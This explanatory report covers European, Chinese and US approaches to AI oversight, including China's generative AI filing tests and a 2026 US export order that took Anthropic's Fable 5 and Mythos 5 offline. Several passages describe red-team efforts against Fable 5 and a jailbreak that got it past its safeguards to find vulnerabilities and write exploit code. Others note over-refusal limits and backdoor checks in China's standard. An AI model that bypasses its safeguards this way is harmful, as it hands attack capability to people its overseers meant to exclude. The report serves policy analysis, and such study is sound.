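The German state has no known stake in DeepL, whose main investors are private venture capital firms. DeepL raised $300 million in 2024 at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by Index Ventures. It said then that more than 100,000 businesses, governments and other organisations used its products, including the state-owned railway Deutsche Bahn. Such customers can demand secure hosting or better translations, but they have no vote on when DeepL releases a model. France has much closer links to Mistral, through Bpifrance and a defence contract.

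DeepL is not typical of German AI developers. Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, set out to build general-purpose language models and focused much of its business on public authorities. Its technology powered F13, an assistant for civil servants in the state of Baden-Württemberg. In 2024 it stopped competing to build ever larger models and turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI. It signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, which is consistent with an expectation that the rules for general-purpose models would apply to it.

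Black Forest Labs, founded in Freiburg in 2024, makes the FLUX image generators. The Commission's rough test covers models that generate images, so FLUX models probably count as general-purpose if their training took enough compute. Whether they qualify for the open-source exemption depends partly on the licence. One early version, FLUX.1 schnell, could qualify because its licence lets anyone use and change it, but another, FLUX.1 dev, would not because it is restricted to non-commercial use. The duty to mark AI-generated content also applies more clearly to a new image than to a translated letter. The AI Office therefore has a more obvious role with these two companies than with DeepL, the German company with the best-known AI product.

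### Berlin's attempt to remove the DeepSeek app

In 2025, before the KI-MIG existed, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to get the chatbot app of the Chinese company DeepSeek off the market. The case concerned users' data, not the dangers of the model.

DeepSeek's app sent users' chats, uploaded files and location data to servers in China. The EU has not issued an adequacy decision for China, which would be a finding that the country protects personal data well enough. Under Article 46 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may therefore send personal data there only if they provide suitable safeguards. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data were safe from Chinese authorities, which have extensive rights of access to data held by companies.

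On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful, or remove the app from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply. It had no office in the EU, and Matussek reported in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that Kamp had not imposed a fine because it could not be enforced in China.

Kamp instead sent notices to the Apple and Google app stores on 27 June under the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025). The Act allows anyone to notify a platform of illegal content, and the platform must then examine the notice and decide what to do. Kamp had coordinated with three other state data protection authorities and informed the office at the Bundesnetzagentur that enforces the Act in Germany.

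A serious weakness of the notices was that Apple and Google could refuse them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether the two companies should be judging complex data protection disputes, and warns that an app could become illegal in one EU country because of a non-binding notice while remaining acceptable in another. This objection to the method is fair, but Kamp had few better options against a company with no European office and no apparent wish to cooperate. The app stores were the only businesses involved that a German regulator could easily reach.

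Removal from the stores would also have had a limited effect. People who had already installed the app might have kept it, and the website would have stayed open. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a German company could run one on its own servers without sending data to China, and Kamp's legal argument would not apply to that use.

Apple and Google both refused to block the app. Kamp's office said in its annual report for 2025 that it would file complaints through the companies' internal procedures and, if those failed, might go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, which cannot impose a binding decision. The KI-MIG would not have given Kamp a stronger tool, because the Bundesnetzagentur's new power to order a system off the market applies to breaches of the AI Act, and Kamp's case rested on the GDPR.

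## China's filing requirement for generative AI services

In mainland China, a company must let officials test its own chatbot before opening it to the public. The UK, France and Germany have no such rule for general chatbots. Chinese law calls the procedure filing (bei'an), not licensing.

China's filing requirement for generative AI grew out of a milder one for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. From March 2022, companies had to file details within 10 working days of launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released the first 30 entries that August. They included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank. In July 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures, which extended filing to generative AI from 15 August.

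### Which services must file

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17 limits the filing duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (English text from AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Roughly, this means services that could shape what many people think or get them to act together.

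The Measures do not define the phrase, and officials seem to read it broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. It concludes that the duty generally applies to all chatbots and image generators open to the public, including those that customers reach through a programming interface (API). The duty may also cover some products meant only for businesses.

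| What a company does in mainland China | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Trains and tests a model in its own lab | Nothing |
| Gives a model only to its own staff | Nothing |
| Offers a service only to people abroad | Nothing |
| Opens its own model to the public as a chatbot | Full filing |
| Offers the public a product that calls a model someone else has filed | Local registration |

Foreign companies that serve the mainland from abroad must follow the same rules. If they don't, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other authorities to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service.

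### From application to filing number

A guide for companies, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the steps for a full filing:

1. The company gets a form from the internet office of its province.
2. It tests its own model and writes a safety assessment report. It also prepares its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
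3. It submits these papers along with test accounts. Some accounts have the company's extra content filters switched on and others have them off, so officials can see what the model produces by itself.
4. The provincial office checks the papers and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the papers or the model and applies again.
5. The CAC in Beijing reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical assessment. If the service passes, it gets a filing number. If not, the company has to start again.

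Practice may vary between provinces. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they only forward the paperwork. Some lawyers said the CAC uses outside agencies for testing. Companies usually also complete the older algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.

The CAC publishes the names of services that pass. Each must show its model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on its product page. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) gives the number for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, as ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, which combines Alibaba's home province, the model's Chinese name and what looks like a date.

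Products that directly use a model someone else has filed can go through registration, which is a lighter procedure than filing. For example, a travel company that uses Qwen to answer questions on its help page would register with the local internet office. It would not have to submit a safety assessment report, and would receive an "online number" instead of a filing number. Shanghai had registered 211 such services by 3 August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

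### The tests in the national standard

The detailed tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, so an applicant that ignored it would be taking a risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it.

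| Material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% acceptable |
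| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

A company must also reject any source of training data, such as a website, if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it every week, and it must update its question banks every month.

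Suppose Tern, a Chinese company, plans to train a text chatbot on 200 million documents. Its staff read 4,000 of them and find banned content in 130, for a pass rate of 96.75%. Its software then checks 20 million documents and flags 500,000, for a pass rate of 97.5%. That is half a point below the required 98%, so Tern filters the data again until the software flags only 300,000, which raises the pass rate to 98.5%.

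Once Tern has trained the model, its staff grade 1,000 answers and find 62 unacceptable, and its software finds 80 in another 1,000. Both results pass, since the limit is 100. The model must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, but it refuses only 279. Tern trains it to be more cautious, and it then refuses 291. However, it now also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, which is over the limit of 15, so Tern has to train it again.

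The questions a model must not refuse cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. To pass, a chatbot must therefore give acceptable answers to some political questions rather than refuse them all.

The pass marks are not especially strict. A model can pass with banned content in one answer in ten, although the test questions are meant to provoke such content and the company can add filters to the model. The refusal samples are also small, so a model that falls short of the standard can pass by chance. One that would refuse 94% of forbidden questions in the long run would still pass about one time in four on a random sample of 300. CSET doubts how far the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers.

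### Political content and safety

The question bank must cover 31 risks, which the standard sorts into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and health | 7 | 140 |
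| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can divide the other 870 as it likes.

Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national interest or image, and encouraging separatism or undermining social stability. Others, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, would concern regulators in most countries. "False and harmful information" could fall into either category, depending on who decides what is false.

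Several items in the standard concern safety in the ordinary sense, including risks to health and privacy. Companies are also instructed to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and to watch for attacks through malicious inputs. But the 31 risks do not explicitly include help with biological weapons, skill at hacking, or AI systems that escape human control. Officials could perhaps treat the first two as national security threats, but the standard has no separate test for them. A model could pass every test in the table without anyone measuring the abilities that Britain's AI Security Institute looks for.

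Officials do not publish what they themselves test. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be the priority. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* similarly concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

### Totals, waiting times and penalties

The number of services on the official lists has grown quickly:

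| Up to | Filed | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations are growing even faster, and in September and October they outnumbered new filings by 224 to 133. The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the December totals, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives the February totals. The June and August figures are derived from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

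The new entries include seven services that run AI on the phone itself. They completed filing in July 2026 and include Apple's, Huawei's, Xiaomi's and Samsung's, according to Sina's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026). A phone can run a model without an internet connection, but the company still has to control what the model produces. The national standard requires these services to check their output against keyword lists that the company updates whenever the phone goes online, and to keep safety logs.

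A full filing usually takes two to five months, and the review of a product built on an existing model usually takes two or three, according to *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 entries in the generative AI lists and a related algorithm registry. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time for companies there to two months by giving applicants individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

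Apple probably waited much longer. Its filing number contains the digits 20250616. If this is the date officials opened the file, Apple waited 13 months for its listing in July 2026. Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook, said in October that a test version would come out later that month, without the AI version of Siri.

Nobody outside the government knows how many applications fail, because the CAC lists only the successful ones. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can always adjust its model and try again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed filing. Officials had not necessarily rejected the rest. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

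The Interim Measures set no fine of their own for launching without filing. Article 21 refers to the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order the company to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

App stores can also act before officials do. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store said it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. The store explained that the apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China, as quoted in the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023).

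More recent enforcement has been on a much larger scale. In July 2026 the CAC said that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Products can break Chinese AI rules in many ways, so this is not a count of services that launched without filing.

### Is filing a form of approval?

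Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy, both quoted by Bit Wise, reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices "instead of obtaining a license". Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

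The legal texts support Zhang's view. Article 17 requires a security assessment and the "formalities" of filing, but it does not say that a company must wait for an answer. Article 23 covers permits separately and requires one only where another law or regulation does. China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating new licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are such rules. The 2022 rules on algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, also allow companies to file after launch and require officials to accept complete paperwork within 30 working days.

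Official practice supports Sheehan. Officials test the model before the public can use it, ask for changes and issue a filing number only when they are satisfied. Bit Wise found the procedures poorly formalised and constantly changing, but was confident that regulators can keep a service offline if they dislike its content controls. Zhang's description fits the local registration of products built on filed models better than it fits a full filing.

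News reports on Apple also differ on whether the filing is an approval or a registration. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) describes the July listing as approval, while *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China* (Sellers, 2026) describes it as registration. Cook said "approved". The filing is now also linked to a real licence, the network access licence that China requires for phones. China Daily reported that the record for Apple's first foldable phone now includes the filing number of the AI model installed on it.

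Full filing is therefore best understood as prior approval in practice, though only for services open to the public. A company refused an ordinary licence would normally receive reasons that it could challenge. A company that doesn't get through the filing process may instead receive another request for changes, with no final decision to appeal. The arrangement also suits the regulator, which can tighten or loosen the tests without a change in the law.

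A new AI law could settle the matter. Merits & Tree reported in July 2026 that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, wanted to speed up work on one.

### DeepSeek's updates and open weights

Approval of a service does not mean approval of every model it later runs on. DeepSeek released several major models in 2025, including R1, V3.1 and V3.2, but Qian found only one entry for "DeepSeek" in the list of generative AI services. Alibaba's many versions of Qwen also shared a single entry. Bit Wise describes continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, so officials may still hear about updates. Under the national standard, a company should also repeat its safety assessment after an important update, but it conducts the assessment itself.

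The CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, among more than a thousand filed services. On 9 November Apple completed a filing to extend its service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Adding a new kind of device can lead to a new public entry, but replacing the model with a far more capable one usually hasn't. This makes some sense if the main concern is what a chatbot says about politics, but it would be a poor way to control dangerous abilities, which tend to grow with each new model.

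The Interim Measures do not mention open-weight releases such as DeepSeek's. They seem to require DeepSeek to file its chatbot and API but not its weights. Article 2 exempts companies that develop AI without providing a service to the mainland public, and someone who downloads the weights runs the model without any service from DeepSeek. Officials could dispute this, since the definition of a provider includes those who offer services through "other means".

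The duty then falls on whoever offers the downloaded model to the public. A hospital in Hangzhou that runs DeepSeek's model for its own doctors does not need to file. If it offered the same model to patients on a public website, it would probably have to register. If it first trained the model further on medical texts, it would probably need a full filing, since such adaptation counts as developing a model in Qian's analysis. A German company that downloads the weights to serve German customers does not have to file in China.

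Filing therefore gives the CAC no control over copies of a model abroad, and little over copies that people in China run privately. Similar limits apply to downloaded copies of Mistral's Large 4.

### Private companies and state shareholders

Qian's analysis of filings up to November 2025 found that private companies had led both the development of models and their use in products since 2023. State-owned enterprises were becoming more active but were still secondary. China Mobile had three models of its own in the list, China Telecom five and the computing group Inspur seven. The analysis suggests that the Chinese state does not direct the whole industry in a race with the US, although its strict control over public services has encouraged the view that it does.

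State bodies mostly built or used specialised tools. Tongji University filed CivilGPT, a model for civil engineering. Public hospitals registered five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks registered seven customer service assistants. The Chinese state is thus a customer of AI developers, like the French state, though these entries do not show how much it spends.

Local governments also pay companies to file. Dozens of cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000) for each filing, and Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Five provinces and cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, account for more than 80% of the entries. Qian sees this as competition between local governments, not central planning, and warns that some companies may file mainly for the money.

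The registry is good evidence of who builds public AI services but weaker evidence of who has power over them. It counts a small chatbot and a leading model as one entry each, leaves out military and internal systems, and does not list companies' shareholders. A private company can also choose its own products and still have to satisfy the CAC before launching them. The evidence counts against a central plan for the industry, but not against strong state control of the content its products may generate.

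Some private developers have state shareholders too, though the CAC can keep a new chatbot offline without owning a stake in its developer. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund under the CAC, bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot. The company also gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Investors call such a stake a "golden share" because it carries more influence than its size suggests. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, raised money from funds belonging to several city governments before it listed in Hong Kong.

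## The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US has no equivalent of China's filing system, and developers can release models without government approval. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models that were among the world's most capable, and the company switched both off worldwide three days after launching them. Ten days before the department acted, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government their models.

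### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted partners, who could use it for defensive cybersecurity through a programme called Project Glasswing.

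In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, US officials, Britain's AISI and private testers worked with Anthropic and spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method of bypassing the safeguards that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

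At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. A Bloomberg report republished by NewsTimes (2026) said that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its older models running.

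Talks started immediately. Freifeld of Reuters reported on Monday 15 June that senior technical staff from Anthropic were due at the Commerce Department that day.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now offer Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because officials could check its short list of customers one by one.

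The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
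| 26 June to 1 July | No customers | A set of US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | The same organisations, with talks about adding others |

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped service for everyone

Lutnick did not forbid Americans in the US to use the models. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving those users, but it had difficulty telling them apart from everyone else.

US export law treats some transfers inside the country as exports, known as "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in the same office, the law may treat this as sending the technology to France. Lutnick's letter covered both ordinary and deemed exports, so Anthropic had to cut off people abroad as well as foreign nationals in the US, including some of its own staff.

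Blocking foreign internet addresses would have stopped a customer in Paris but not a French student in Boston. Email addresses and payment cards don't reveal citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It faced penalties for mistakes and had almost no time to prepare, so a complete shutdown was the safest way to comply.

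Anthropic may be better prepared for another order. HSF Kramer noticed that the company changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic could reliably identify Americans, they would keep access under a similar order while customers in the UK, France and Germany lost it. European governments would then have more reason to worry about depending on American models.

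The order was legally unusual because it combined a power to stop with a requirement for prior approval. It removed a model already on the market, and it barred Anthropic from serving foreign users until the department granted a licence or lifted the order.

### The government's security reasons

Lutnick warned in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Freifeld, who saw a copy. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details.

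The company later said the immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same attack code, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that its safeguards had blocked out of caution.

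If these results are right, the Amazon technique gave attackers almost nothing new. But they come from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back and had mentioned only "minor vulnerabilities" in its 12 June statement, not the attack code. The government could also reasonably worry about more than this one technique. Anthropic says Fable 5's underlying model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public, and Amazon's researchers had found a gap in them.

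Anthropic mainly objected that no developer could meet the government's apparent standard. It suspects that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Any rule that treats every narrow jailbreak alike would probably have that effect. A government could avoid the problem by acting only when a jailbreak gives attackers much more capability than they already have. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale along these lines with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

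Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before a House committee in July. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. S&P Global (2026) reported that he declined to confirm press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body.

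CAISI's researchers later tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with an unacceptable risk on 12 June, unless officials worried more about the underlying model than its safeguards.

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic worked with the government on an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

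### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to the legal website Just Security, the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HSF Kramer writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

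Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

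The most serious doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Someone who uses Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS itself explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

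The essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source. The essay argues that a model's answers likewise should not count as exports of the model just because someone could learn about the model from them.

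Commerce's best reply is probably that remote access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own system on the answers, copying some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the department's earlier guidance weakens the argument. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have widely relied on as saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

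The breadth of the order is also hard to defend. The rule on military intelligence users applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but the firm calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

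Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, which the 2018 Act requires it to do before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models on the market had the same abilities, and whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem voluntarily.

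Kessler told the July hearing that "is informed" letters do not need formal consent from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That explanation may justify using the military intelligence rule, but it does not clearly answer the question about emerging technologies, for which the Act has a separate procedure.

### The customer lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued the federal government. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, filed the suit in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under export law, and that an AI model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic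 sanctions.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers. The judge therefore never decided whether the order was legal, and the department can still use the same legal theory again. Another developer could challenge such an order but would probably lose weeks of sales before a court ruled, whereas Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks by negotiating.

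### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

When the government acted against Anthropic, it already had a voluntary scheme for examining models but had not yet worked out the details. Trump created the scheme on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides what level of ability makes something a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

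1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. It can work with officials to choose those partners, for example banks or power companies that want to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public launch. Suppose Tern plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 15 October. The government could have the model from 1 September, six weeks before the public. The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming during that time.

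Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump could not easily have created such a requirement. According to a second article in Just Security, compulsory licensing would need a basis in an existing law or a new Act of Congress, and courts would quickly block a scheme without that basis.

The disclaimer limits only the executive order's section on frontier models. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws already give government departments, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Lutnick could therefore send his letter ten days later without breaching the order, though he still needed a sound basis in export law.

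### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The government has kept the text secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings.

Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model must be kept in a highly secure environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release. Testing a nearly finished version makes the results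 more relevant to the public, but leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

The secrecy makes the scheme harder to use. Axios reported in September that companies at the early-August briefing could not scan or photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory. Companies that officials did not invite may stay out because they know too little about the scheme, a concern that Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) found in the industry. There is good reason to classify the tests themselves, because a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to see why the procedure must also be secret.

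The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question mattered to Britain because in September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them.

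### CAISI's agreements

CAISI was already testing models by agreement with developers before the executive order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, made an agreement with CAISI in May 2026. By the time Trump signed the order, it had promised early access to both the British and American governments.

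Like AISI in Britain, CAISI has no power to block a release. But it may have more influence than AISI, because it belongs to the department that controls exports, and Kessler's testimony suggests that its assessments can inform decisions about export orders.

The executive order gives CAISI no named role. It puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are covered, and requires only consultation with the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. A Commerce spokesperson declined to explain the omission to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The choice of agencies fits the order's narrow subject. Its threshold is based on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon might not meet it.

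### The request to OpenAI

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, US officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 models. No export order is known to have accompanied the request. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that a limited number of organisations vetted by the government would get the models first.

OpenAI had already shown the government what the models could do. It called the limited launch a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability within weeks, while officials finished the new framework. The company was already following much of the executive order's procedure before that procedure was in place.

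Anthropic also made new promises as it recovered Fable 5. On 30 June it said it would give government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and provide technical staff and computing power for testing them. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks and to show them its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier work, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which suggests that the promises helped to get the controls lifted.

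### The September accord

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The companies promised technical controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called the accord voluntary but "morally binding", and noted that federal legislation might follow. The White House also presented a new executive order that day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's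 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

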